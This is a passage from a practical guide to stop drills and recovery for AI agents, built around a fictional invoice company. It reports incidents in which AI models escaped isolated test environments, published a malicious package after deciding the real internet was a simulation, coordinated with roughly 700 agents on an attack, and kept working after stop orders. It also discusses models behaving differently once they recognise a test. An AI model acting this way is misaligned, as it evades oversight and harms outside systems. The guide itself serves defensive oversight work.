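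Irregular's explanations are less complete. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg interview, reports that the isolation controls "were not configured for the tests". A company representative told CTech that models mistook the real address for part of the challenge in a tiny fraction of cases, sometimes only after hundreds of steps. Irregular also said it had disabled the evaluation and notified the affected parties. But its post *Addressing Recent Incidents* refers to "a few interactions" with its environments, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the post gives no total count, dates or named owners for the repairs. Irregular says the disclosed cases came from a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three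 incidents involved a different one.

Constantin sees the incident as a failure to manage a supplier, since the models were doing what the exercise asked and the containment was missing. Anthropic largely agrees, but says the model that published the package went to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior". The missing containment is the more useful lesson for someone building a stop drill, because telling a model that it has no internet access does not remove the access. In the UK AI Security Institute's runs of July 2026, by contrast, the testers deliberately gave a model access to the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

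A stop drill should also leave the models' usual safeguards against misuse on, as they are in production. In these evaluations, Anthropic accepted the risk of running the models without them because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. A company testing its emergency stop has no such reason to remove them.

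### Proving isolation before the drill

If Irregular had isolation controls but nobody had configured them for these tests, a reviewer could have approved the design and missed the fault. Proof of isolation has to come from the running environment, after its last change and shortly before the drill.

Someone other than the environment's builder should provide the proof. A builder will tend to check the exits they remember closing, while someone else may think to ask about the connection the mail server uses for updates. The invoice company can use an engineer from another team, provided that engineer has the authority to block the drill. For AI developers, the October practices go further and recommend outside auditors and evaluators, as well as a decision by senior leaders that the risk is acceptable.

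The checker logs in to the machine the agent will run on, with the agent's permissions, and tries to connect to systems outside the test environment. They try to load a web page, look up an internet address, send an email, download software, and connect to the live bank service and the company's internal network, which holds the real payment records. They then repeat these attempts from the second agent's machine and from the stand-in services, because an agent that can't reach the internet directly may be able to reach it through one of those.

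An error message is weak evidence that a request failed to arrive, because the request may have arrived and only the reply got lost. The checker should therefore send some requests to a company-owned server outside the environment and read its log afterwards. Before doing so, the checker contacts the server from an ordinary office computer and confirms that the visit appears in the log. Otherwise, an empty log could mean that the server is broken rather than that the environment is sealed.

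According to Anthropic, measures that could have helped include carefully checking every internet path before the evaluations, monitoring the logs in real time, and reviewing them more thoroughly afterwards. Monitoring and review are still necessary after a successful check, because the checker can test only the paths they think of. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out through a flaw nobody knew about. The outside server should keep recording during the drill, and any visit from the test environment is a reason to abort.

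Whoever checks the isolation should keep a short record of their name, the time, the configuration, and every attempt and its outcome. The SC Media commentary argues that each evaluation should leave such a "receipt". If an evaluator discovers a configuration error three months later, the customer will want to know which tests it affected. An organisation that hires a contractor for its drills should require this record in the contract and make a few of the attempts itself. If nobody can show that the environment is isolated, the organisation doesn't start the drill and records the test as blocked.

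Checking the isolation this way is a lot of work for a drill with fictional invoices, so the effort should depend on what the agent could do if it got out. An agent that can only draft emails needs a shorter check than one that can move money or change computer networks. Even the shorter check should include an attempt to connect to the outside from within the running environment, because that would have exposed the open connection in the Irregular tests.

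### Marking exercise messages

Isolation protects outsiders from the fictional work, but the company's own staff still receive alerts and phone calls about it and can mistake these for real ones. In Hawaii on 13 January 2018, an official who had just received a drill message warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile.

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the preliminary findings of an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications networks. The night supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency decided to run a drill without notice during the morning shift change, when responding would be difficult. The day supervisor mistakenly thought the drill was for the departing night staff and was not there to supervise when it began.

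At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the day staff, posing as the US military command for the Pacific, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but, contrary to the drill procedure, also contained the text of a live alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". Other officers in the room understood that an exercise was starting.

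At 8:07 this officer chose the live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software displayed the same prompt for both, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked yes. The others found out a minute later, when the officer's phone sounded the alarm.

The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, but a cancellation only stops further transmission. It doesn't recall the messages already on people's phones or tell anyone that the danger is over. The agency had no procedure for a false alert. It posted a correction on social media at 8:20 and sent one through the alert systems at 8:45, 38 minutes after the original. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley could not judge whether the officer had believed the missile was real or had selected the wrong message by accident. The software's design would have made either mistake easy.

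KALW's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reports the FCC's simplest recommendation, to drop the phrase "This is not a drill" from exercises. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) quotes the rest. The FCC wanted agencies to limit who can write or change drill messages, separate the live and test systems, and have the software show exactly what it is about to send. It also told them to consider carefully how often to hold drills without notice, and to supervise those drills.

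Another recommendation was to have a second person check every high-impact alert and every test. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told the Senate that a second check would have prevented the false alert, since only one officer had misunderstood. An emergency stop is different, because waiting for a second person lets the faulty system keep running, and a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a false missile warning. The invoice company should require two people to start a drill but let one person order a stop.

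In July 2018 the FCC (2018) set out procedures for "live code" tests, which use the same alert codes and processes as a real emergency, so agencies don't have to rehearse only on imitations. Because these tests reach the public by design, they need warnings that an internal drill doesn't.

At the invoice company, every alert, call and email to staff should begin and end with the word "exercise", and nothing in between should contradict it. The test version of the stop screen should have its own colour, and its confirmation question should name the target, for example "Stop the exercise invoice agent?" Wiley found that other alert software already used colour coding and watermarks in this way. The company needs an agreed phrase for a real emergency, so that an engineer who sees the live agent misbehave during the drill can tell colleagues it is real. Someone outside the drill should watch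 the live agent throughout. The planner should have a correction ready to send to the bank and suppliers in case an exercise message reaches them.

The test label belongs on messages to people, not on the invoices that the agent reads. The agent's outgoing emails are harder to handle, because a leaked one should be recognisable as a test. The builder can have the imitation mail server add the label after the agent sends the email.

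### When a system recognises a test

The label is hidden from the agent because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the conditions of an emissions test and run the engine more cleanly than on the road. An AI model can change its behaviour without being deliberately designed to, because it can infer from its surroundings that it may be in a test, and that inference can affect what it does next.

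Anthropic's account contains direct evidence, because its investigators could read the models' written reasoning. The model that published the malicious package first noted that doing so on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities vouching for the security of its connections and because the computers gave the year, correctly, as 2026. It never reconsidered, and when real computers began to install the package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

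The other two models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and carried on. In two of those runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer research model concluded that its target had no connection to the challenge and stopped on its own. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison, so they are poor evidence that newer models are safer. They do show that a model can be wrong about whether it is in a test, and that it may do things in a supposed simulation that it has described as unacceptable in reality.

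In these runs, the models had instructions to attack something and took more risks because they thought nothing was real. An agent in a stop drill may instead be more cautious if it concludes that people are watching how it responds, and stop as ordered when it would otherwise have finished its task first. The Anthropic incidents don't show how often this happens, and a planner can't rule it out just because an agent stopped properly in a drill.

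How much it matters that an agent recognises a drill depends on how the stop works. Ending the agent's process, cutting its network connection and revoking its credentials are controls that act from outside the agent. If they work on an agent that has recognised the drill, they should also work on one that hasn't, unless the agent actively interferes with them. The result is much less certain for an orderly stop, because it depends on the agent cooperating during the 20 seconds it has to finish, and a pass shows only that it cooperated under the conditions of the drill. Recognition can also distort the measurement of residual action, because an agent that suspects a test may start fewer tasks before the stop order, leaving fewer in the queue that could go wrong.

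The company should give the test agent its production instructions unchanged, without saying that the work is a simulation. If the isolation fails, the agent at least won't have been falsely assured that its actions are harmless. Anthropic suggests that its models might have behaved differently if the instructions had told them they had internet access, and that they probably wouldn't have gone online if the instructions had made clear which systems were in scope. The production instructions should already contain those limits.

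Realistic details also help. The invoices should vary in length and contain occasional errors, and the agent should have been working for a while before the alert arrives. But using real suppliers' addresses would risk emailing real people, which the isolated environment is meant to prevent. The reserved address endings are worth keeping even if an agent might notice them, because repeating an unrealistic drill is better than sending a stranger an email that can't be taken back.

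After the drill, an observer should check the agent's written reasoning for any mention of a test. If there is none, the agent may still have suspected one, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its behaviour. If the reasoning does mention a test, the team can still accept the result for the outside controls, but it should repeat the drill for the orderly stop with the giveaway removed. The repeat should include a run in which the agent ignores the request to finish, so that the outside control has to cut it off at 20 seconds.

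## Running a stop drill and measuring it

Once its test environment is sealed, the invoice company can check whether the stop command ends both agents. Models have sometimes kept working after being told to stop, so the drill has to test controls outside the model.

### The procedure

The drill needs four people: the engineer, an observer watching the engineer's screen, another watching the receiving systems' logs, and the person who can abort. The imitation bank's next batch of payments is due at 10:30.

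1. List what is running. An observer records every process, credential and scheduled job that belongs to the agents, along with the software versions. Without this list, nobody can tell later whether a process survived the stop or started after it.
2. Start the fictional work at 10:00. By the time of the stop order, the first agent should be halfway through an invoice, with several payments in the bank's queue and an email scheduled for 10:50. The second agent should be corresponding with a supplier. Each item has its own number so that the observers can trace it. They also count the actions per minute, because an agent that happens to be idle will pass almost any stop drill.
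3. Give the stop order at 10:20, in the middle of the work. The engineer uses the normal command and login, and the observer notes the exact second.
4. Watch the receiving systems. The second observer counts every payment that leaves the imitation bank and every email that reaches the mail server after the order, even if the agent's own log doesn't show it.
5. Keep watching after the screen reports a halt. The observers have to stay for longer than the longest delay in the system. With an email due at 10:50 and batches at 10:30 and 11:00, they stay until 11:05.
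6. Try the credentials. From another machine in the test environment, an observer uses each of the agents' credentials to request a harmless action. Every service should refuse. These requests carry a label so that nobody counts them as residual actions.
7. Look for surviving processes. The observer compares what is running now with the first list, paying particular attention to the second agent and anything it started.
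8. Match up the logs. For each numbered item, the observers establish whether it finished before the order, after it or not at all. An item they can't account for points to a gap in the logging.
9. Test the hold. After copying the logs, an observer reboots the agents' server and lets the job scheduler run. Neither should bring an agent back.

Several of these checks also appear in the shutdown drill that Tsipursky proposed to broadband providers in late 2026. He wants someone to independently check the queued actions, credentials, delegated tasks and logs, because a green light on a dashboard is not enough evidence. He also suggests credentials that expire at the end of a maintenance window, with the same limits for every delegated task. The tester has to revoke these credentials, and the observer has to try them, before the window ends. If a credential expires at 11:00 and the observer first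 tries it at 11:05, the service will refuse it whether or not the revocation worked.

The company should run the drill once with the stop command alone and once while also telling the bank to hold the batch. If it always does both, the held batch will hide that the command leaves payments in the queue.

An agent may also stop because the company that supplies its model refuses to continue. OpenAI monitors some of its customers' requests for signs that a model is departing from what its operator intended. In its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI asks customers whose request it has blocked to stop sending further actions for that conversation and not to retry automatically. The customer's own software therefore has to complete the stop. OpenAI automatically blocks only certain types of request. For others, it can alert the customer while the conversation continues, and this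 system doesn't cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface. A customer can rehearse its part without triggering the monitor. The builder makes the test environment return the same refusal, and the observers check that the application neither retries nor carries out actions it had already planned.

### Stopping several agents at once

Agents that stop reliably one at a time may not stop reliably as a group. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, also from late 2026, proposes a "stand-down drill" for agents working as a team. The organisation orders an agent to stand down, then checks that it can no longer access any system and has stopped all activity. The agent should get no access to real systems until the organisation is sure of this.

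The article bases its argument for testing teams of agents on the Hugging Face attack. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were meant to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in the attack. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the numbers are weak evidence about ordinary business agents, but they show that testing a single agent can miss what a group will do.

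Even the invoice company's two agents could restart each other during a stop. If the engineer ends the second agent first, the first may find a supplier email still outstanding and start a replacement for the second. The engineer should therefore block new processes before ending the existing ones, and the drill should check that the block works.

A larger company might have three invoice agents that share one list of work. Its drill should include a run in which the engineer stops only one of them. The other two may take over the stopped agent's invoices, including the suspicious ones, and pay them. The takeover is useful if the stopped agent was faulty but harmful if the invoices were fraudulent, so the team has to decide beforehand what should happen to unfinished work.

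Agents can also influence each other through what they leave behind. In the July tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, later agents found and used this material. To check for the same problem safely in a drill, observers can leave a stopped agent's notes in a shared folder, start a fresh agent on another task and see whether it resumes the old work.

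### What to measure

The observers' notes should yield six measures. The table applies them to the company's original incident, in which the alert came at 14:02 and the second agent sent its last email at 14:34.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result in the invoice incident |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each link of the stop chain | The interval between one step and the next | 4 minutes to acknowledge, 9 to decide, 2 to give the order, 17 to take effect |
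| Time to effective stop | From the stop order to the last action | 17 minutes |
| Residual actions | Number of actions after the order, counted at the receiving systems | 10 (nine payments and an email) |
| Share of in-scope processes halted | Processes that end within a set time of the order, divided by those running when it was given | 1 of 2 within a minute |
| Whether the halt held | Any process or action that restarts without authorisation during the watch | Not measured |
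| Collateral stoppage | Other work that the stop interrupted | None known |

Observers can measure detection time more accurately in a drill than in a real incident, because the planner knows exactly when the suspicious invoice entered the system. After a real incident, someone has to reconstruct when the trouble began. The observers also note how long verification takes, because even when the system stops in ten seconds, a team may still have to wait until the afternoon for the bank's records.

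The observers can identify the effective stop only in hindsight, after watching long enough to see that nothing followed, so they should also report how long they watched. Writing "The last payment left at 10:30, and nothing followed before 11:05" is more honest than writing "the agent stopped at 10:30", which doesn't show whether anyone kept watching after that.

The share of processes halted is accurate only if the company has a complete list of them. If two agents are running and the company knows about only one, it will stop that one and report 100%. Counting is harder for large models, which run across data centres around the world that a company may not fully control. The percentage can also mislead when some processes matter more than others. A drill that stops 19 of 20 processes scores 95%, even if the one still running is the one that pays people.

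Measuring collateral stoppage, the legitimate work that a stop interrupts, prevents a team from getting a perfect score by switching everything off. At the invoice company, holding the whole batch would stop the suspicious payments but also delay the wages in it. The observers should count the delayed wages alongside the payments the hold prevented, so that managers can see the disruption the stop causes.

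An organisation that repeats its drills should report the slowest result as well as the average. If nine drills each take five seconds and a tenth takes five minutes, the average is 34.5 seconds, which would meet a one-minute deadline even though the tenth drill missed it by four minutes. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on military systems, also warns about averages. It asks for the configuration, workload and failure conditions behind each result as well. These matter because a stop that takes five seconds on a quiet morning may take much longer at the end of the month, when the queues are full.

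The same article argues that no single response time can prove control, since an office assistant and a system that runs dangerous machinery leave people very different amounts of time to respond. It suggests comparing the time the whole response takes, from detection to confirmation, with the time available before unacceptable harm. The invoice company can estimate the available time from how fast its agent acts.

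### Exposure after the order

The number of actions to expect between the order and the effective stop is

exposure = action rate × time from order to effective stop.

Suppose another company's bank service releases payments one at a time, six a minute. In a drill with fictional payments, the engineer gives the stop order at 10:00:00, and at 10:00:04 the screen confirms that the agent has stopped. The confirmation is correct, but the agent had already passed a queue of approved payments to the bank service, which releases the last one at 10:03:30. The effective stop therefore took three and a half minutes, and 6 × 3.5 = 21 payments left after the order. Someone who relied on the screen's four-second stop time would have expected less than one.

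Solving the formula for time gives a target. If the company can tolerate three payments after the order, the effective stop has to come within 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 minutes, or 30 seconds. If it can't tolerate even one, for example because each payment is very large and irreversible, no emergency stop is fast enough, and the company needs a limit that acts before the payment, such as human approval.

The formula works when actions come at a steady rate. It fails for the original invoice company, where no payments went out for 13 minutes and then nine went out together. A stop order at 14:31 instead of 14:17 would have been too late for that batch, and one at 13:59 would have affected a different batch. For batched work, the company should count the actions at risk in each queue and schedule some drills just before a release and others just after.

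With several agents, the total exposure is the sum of each agent's exposure. An agent that makes six payments a minute and stops within ten seconds contributes one payment. Another that sends three emails a minute and continues for ten minutes contributes 30 emails. Stopping the first agent faster would hardly change the total. But the payment may matter more than all the emails, so observers should report each kind of action separately.

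An agent also keeps acting while people decide whether to stop it. If they take 15 minutes to get from the alert to the order, an agent that makes six payments a minute completes 90 before the order, compared with 21 after it. A company that tests only its controls might spend months reducing the 21 payments and overlook the longer delay before the order.

### Two real stops

A real incident shows how much the measured stop time depends on where the measurement starts. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report OpenAI published five days later. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped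 automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

Other accounts are less clear about when those two and a half hours began. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions the acknowledgement and then says that the run continued for "another two and a half hours". DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of OpenAI's report, puts the first successful query at 09:50, the alert at 10:02, the acknowledgement at 10:05 and the manual stop at 12:34. The stop therefore came 2 hours 32 minutes after the alert and 2 hours 29 minutes after the acknowledgement, so two and a half hours is right to the nearest half hour from either point. The stop came 2 hours 44 minutes after the agent's first successful query.

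Deciding whether to stop the run probably took most of this time. According to Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026), a Hungarian report, it was unclear whether staff had to stop the run by hand once the automatic stop had failed. A drill that measured only how fast people acknowledge an alert would have given OpenAI a high score because it would not have timed this decision.

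The clock times don't show how much the agent did after the alert. DonanımHaber reports that the agent sent the chatbot 18 more questions after its first success, but not how many of them came after 10:02. The agent also gave up on its task at some point. If it gave up well before 12:34, the outside queries had ended long before staff stopped the run.

AISI took much longer to detect its runaway evaluation than to stop it. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, so detection took up to three days. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI says it is now introducing monitoring of each evaluation as it runs.

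| | OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | AISI, 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised activity to alert | 12 minutes | Up to three days |
| Alert to first human response | 3 minutes | Minutes |
| Alert to end of the runs | 2 hours 32 minutes | Within one hour |
| Slowest part of the response | Getting from acknowledgement to a manual stop | Detection |

AISI was faster from the alert onwards, while OpenAI was faster over the whole incident. An organisation that publishes only one of these intervals can choose the more flattering one. Neither set of times records the stop order and its effect separately, so they can't show how quickly the controls worked. A drill can measure this because an observer notes when the engineer enters the command.

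After AISI ended the runs, the agents' public accounts and messages were still online, along with a proposed code change containing malicious code. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted this material, to remove it. None of it counts as a residual action if it appeared before the stop order, but another agent or an unsuspecting person could still have acted on it. Observers in a drill should list such material separately from residual actions.

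Both organisations stopped more than the runs that had gone wrong. AISI ended all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to its statement in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The wider pauses were deliberate, since other runs might have had the same fault, unlike collateral stoppage in a drill, where a control halts work that nobody meant to halt. But both kinds are disruptive, and an engineer who expects one stop to spread to everything may hesitate to order it.

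### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The September incident tested safeguards that OpenAI had strengthened after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades proved insufficient. Under one of these upgrades, when monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, and staff pause the agent unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

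A separate target gives the monitoring system 30 minutes to issue an alert after it detects worrying activity. An agent could therefore continue for an hour, taking 360 actions at six a minute, without anyone missing a deadline. An hour is easier to defend for training runs than for an agent that makes payments, because many alerts during training may be false and each pause wastes expensive computing time.

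The rule covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) when they involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI extended the rule in August to all tool use by Astra, a more capable model. The September run probably fell under the rule, since it involved training with tools and had set off a highest-priority alert. The deadline for a pause, counted from the alert at 10:02, was 10:32. Staff stopped the run two hours and two minutes later.

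The rule tells people what to do if they can't decide whether an alert is real, but the staff in September were unsure whether a person had to act when the automatic stop failed. A company can rehearse this situation by disabling the automatic stop in the test environment without telling the responders. Observers then time how long someone takes to notice that the agent is still running, and how much longer that person takes to stop it by hand. DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI has begun to test its alert chain.

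OpenAI has also replaced part of its stop system with Control Room, a central service announced in November 2026 that checks whether each research job may continue before a model produces more output. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that output ends at most 35 seconds after the service receives an instruction to stop a job. The delay occurs because the system reuses stored permissions instead of checking every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

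Thirty-five seconds is much shorter than two and a half hours, but the two figures cover different intervals. The September interval began with the alert and included people's indecision. The Control Room figure starts with the order and ends when the model stops producing output. A program the model has already launched could still be running then, so the effective stop may come later. The number of agents also matters. If 700 agents each acted once a minute, they would complete about 400 actions in 35 seconds.

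Two features of Control Room are relevant to the completeness measures. According to The Insider, OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system, which helps keep the list of in-scope processes accurate. And if Control Room itself fails, it denies all requests, so a fault can't leave jobs running without supervision. But this also means that a failure in one service can halt research that has nothing wrong with it. A drill should include such a failure to confirm that the jobs stop and to find out what else stops with them.

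### Announced and unannounced drills

It is better to start with an announced drill, because participants can prepare the logs and study what happens without having to work out whether the emergency is real. The announcement hardly affects the controls, since a command to revoke a credential takes just as long to work whether or not the engineer expected to give it. An announced drill is therefore about as informative as a surprise drill for measuring the time from order to effective stop, the number of residual actions and the share of processes halted.

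An announced drill gives a poor estimate of how fast people respond. If everyone knows that an alert will arrive at ten on Tuesday, the engineer will be at the screen with a working password and the deputy will have a phone in hand. An unannounced drill can show that the password expired last month or that the deputy's phone is silent at night. If the engineer acknowledges an expected alert in 20 seconds but an unexpected one in 11 minutes, the company should look at how alerts reach people before it buys faster stop controls.

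Surprise is less useful for testing the decision to stop, because every message carries the word "exercise" and the duty manager knows that no real supplier will go unpaid. Removing the label would make the decision more realistic but could lead someone to stop the live agent or call the real bank. Hawaii's false missile alert is a strong reason to keep the label, even though the result is less realistic.

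The invoice company can surprise its staff without repeating Hawaii's mistakes. It tells them that a drill will take place in the next month, but not on which day. The planner, the person who can abort the drill, the colleague watching the live agent and the supervisor on duty all know the exact time. Handovers are worth testing because it can become unclear who is responsible, as happened in Hawaii. But the company should run drills in the middle of a shift first, and it should tell both supervisors before it tries one at a handover.

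The planner also needs a reason to call off a surprise drill, such as a real incident, a colleague's absence or an unusually heavy workload. But if the planner calls off a drill because the only person able to stop the agent is on holiday, the company has found a gap in cover that it needs to fix.

OpenAI's security testing could supply unannounced drills. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet from its isolated research systems. These attacks test containment. If OpenAI sent some of the resulting alerts to on-call staff, labelled as exercises, it could also measure how long people take to order a stop when they have no advance notice of the drill.

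## Rehearsing recovery and work without the stopped system

At the end of a stop drill, the invoice company has two halted agents, a pile of half-processed invoices and suppliers who still expect to be paid. In a real emergency, the duty manager thinks about these problems before ordering a stop. If nobody has ever restarted the agents or paid an invoice by hand, the manager has good reason to delay, and a stop that people are afraid to use is weak even if the command works in four seconds.

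### What a stop costs

A short calculation shows how much the cost of stopping matters. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm that a prompt stop would prevent, and C the cost of stopping and recovering. The company pays C even if the alarm turns out to be false, so stopping is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H.

Suppose the bad payments would cost $50,000. If a stop leaves the finance department unable to pay anyone for two days, at a cost of $20,000, the manager should stop the agent only if the alarm is more than 40% likely to be real. If rehearsing the recovery cuts that cost to $2,000, the threshold falls to 4%, and the manager no longer needs nine minutes to find out whether a supplier has changed banks.

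Few managers know these numbers during an emergency, and fear of blame for a needless stop may influence them more than the money. When stops cost less, the company can justify stopping on weaker evidence, which leads to more false alarms. At the 4% threshold, 24 stops in 25 are unnecessary, and the 25 together cost $50,000, as much as the harm they prevent. Staff who experience that many false alarms may take alerts less seriously, so the company should improve its monitor as well as its recovery.

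A stop is more disruptive when nobody is sure what an agent has touched. Japan AISI, the country's AI Safety Institute, warns that an organisation that can't grasp the scope of an AI incident may suspend far more than it needs to. Someone also has to represent the service that a stop would interrupt. The FedScoop opinion piece *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* recommends that a "mission owner" authorise such a response and that exercises record its effect on the service. That person can use a recovery drill to estimate how long the interruption is likely to last.

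### From the halt to a clean copy

The recovery drill takes place in the same isolated environment as the stop drill and starts where that drill ended. The planner first hides some faults in the unfinished work, such as a payment that the imitation bank has released but the ledger doesn't show. The recovery team doesn't see the list of faults, so observers can later count how many it found. The company can base the scenario on its own incident with the nine payments. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes how Google staff re-create real incidents in a role-play they call the Wheel of Misfortune.

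Before repairing anything, the team copies the evidence, because a restart can overwrite it. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six things to collect: the prompt and its context, the tools available to the agent, its actions and decisions, the record of who gave it authority and what it delegated, the effects of its output on other systems, and its configuration. At the invoice company, an observer then opens the copies on another computer to confirm they are readable. The company should also check how long it keeps its logs. Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, according to TechRadar. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days couldn't reconstruct an incident it detected that late.

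The team next uses bank and mail server records to establish what the agents did before the halt. It should go back past the first alert to the last time someone confirmed that the agents were working properly. In a factory, this may mean checking machine settings. In a 2026 survey on AI threats, the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asked organisations about AI in their industrial operations. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that 26% of these industrial AI deployments could write data or commands to the control systems, and that respondents were unsure about another 26%. An operator who doesn't know whether the AI could change a temperature limit has to check every limit after a stop.

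The team then checks the half-finished invoices. The agent may have been stopped after making a payment but before recording it, so the team compares the company's ledger with the bank's records for each invoice.

| Ledger | Bank | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | No record | Have a person review the invoice and pay it by hand if it is genuine |
| Unpaid | Paid | Enter the payment in the ledger so that nobody makes it again |
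| Paid | Waiting in the queue | Hold the payment until a person has confirmed the account |
| Paid | Refused | Correct the ledger and find out why the bank refused |

The team may miss an invoice that the bank has already paid and submit it again. If every payment carries a unique reference and the bank service checks for repeats, it can reject the duplicate. The drill should send a duplicate to test this, but only the real bank's test service or contract can confirm what that bank would do.

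The team can reverse some of the agent's actions. The bank can cancel a payment in its queue, but once the money has left, a recall may depend on whether it is still in the recipient's account. The chance of recovering it falls by the hour, so one person should phone the bank while another copies the evidence. Nobody can take back an email, so the team drafts a correction. Companies can also make more actions reversible beforehand. In May, CISA (2026), the NSA and agencies from four other countries released guidance on AI agents that puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted in the newsletter TinyFish. The invoice company could hold the first payment to any new bank account for a day, which would have left time to cancel the suspicious payments but would also delay payments to honest suppliers.

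The team then rebuilds the agents from a known good copy, which has to be older than the fault. Last night's copy of the supplier file doesn't contain the bank account that somebody added this morning, but it also lacks any genuine changes made after it was saved. The team has to check each of those changes and re-enter them by hand.

A backup that nobody has tried to restore may not exist. GitLab, which hosts software projects, learned this in 2017, according to its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*. An engineer trying to repair a standby database deleted the data on the main server by mistake. They cancelled the command within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone. GitLab then found that the storage for its regular backups was empty. The backup program was too old for the database and had been failing, and the mail system had rejected the error messages.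 Disk snapshots, another kind of copy, had never been switched on for the database servers.

GitLab was lucky that an engineer had manually made a snapshot for unrelated work about six hours before the deletion. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the snapshot was on slow disks. The company permanently lost database changes made after 17:20 that day, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. It nominally had several backup methods, but nobody was responsible for testing them. A monthly attempt to restore a backup onto a spare machine would have revealed the empty storage and how slow the disks were.

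### Testing the repair and authorising the restart

Key Practice 7 of the October 2026 document from NIST, the NSA and CISA covers recovery, and most of it applies to the invoice company as well as to AI developers. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, the organisation should rebuild from verified baselines of the model weights, the software around the model, the container images (packaged copies of the programs) and the tool settings. It should also patch or report any vulnerability the agent exploited. The invoice company rents its model and can't verify the weights, so it has to record which version its supplier runs and ask whether that version has changed.

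Before the restart, the organisation checks that its monitors, logs, list of permitted network destinations, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work. The invoice company therefore has to repeat part of its stop drill on the rebuilt agents. Chemical plants and other industrial sites must also test the systems that shut down a dangerous process. Teaching notes by LMU (2026) on industrial recovery call full validation of safety systems, including the emergency shutdown sequence, "non-negotiable regardless of production pressure".

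Key Practice 7 also includes checking whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, and suggests replaying the incident to find out. The invoice company can send the agent's recorded actions to the repaired controls, which tests whether they block these particular payments. Or it can give the rebuilt agent the same invoices and emails and watch what it does. A single run of the rebuilt agent proves little because an AI system may respond differently to similar inputs. If the agent happens to reject the suspicious invoice this time, the run leaves the controls untested. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop said this variation also makes incidents hard to reproduce.

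The team should start with the recorded actions and send them to a copy of the old controls first. If the old controls block the payments too, the replay has left out whatever let them through in the real incident, and a pass with the new controls would not show that the repair works. After a valid pass, the team varies the details. A repair that blocks payments to accounts added the same day will pass an exact replay, but a fraudster could avoid it by waiting until the next day.

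AI developers face a further problem when an incident happens during training, because the model may already have learned from it. The document calls for "training-safe recovery", a procedure that neither reinforces the behaviour behind the incident nor makes future misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, a developer who resumes from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made after the incident may keep what the model learned by breaking out. Penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving is also risky, because the model might learn to avoid the monitor instead.

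Somebody then has to authorise the restart. Key Practice 7 calls for a written decision that states the remaining risk, followed by an after-action report. At the invoice company, the engineer who made the repair shouldn't approve the restart. The planner can test the approval by withholding one result, such as the check on the second agent's credentials, and telling the manager that suppliers are complaining. The manager passes if they notice the missing result and refuse to restart the agent.

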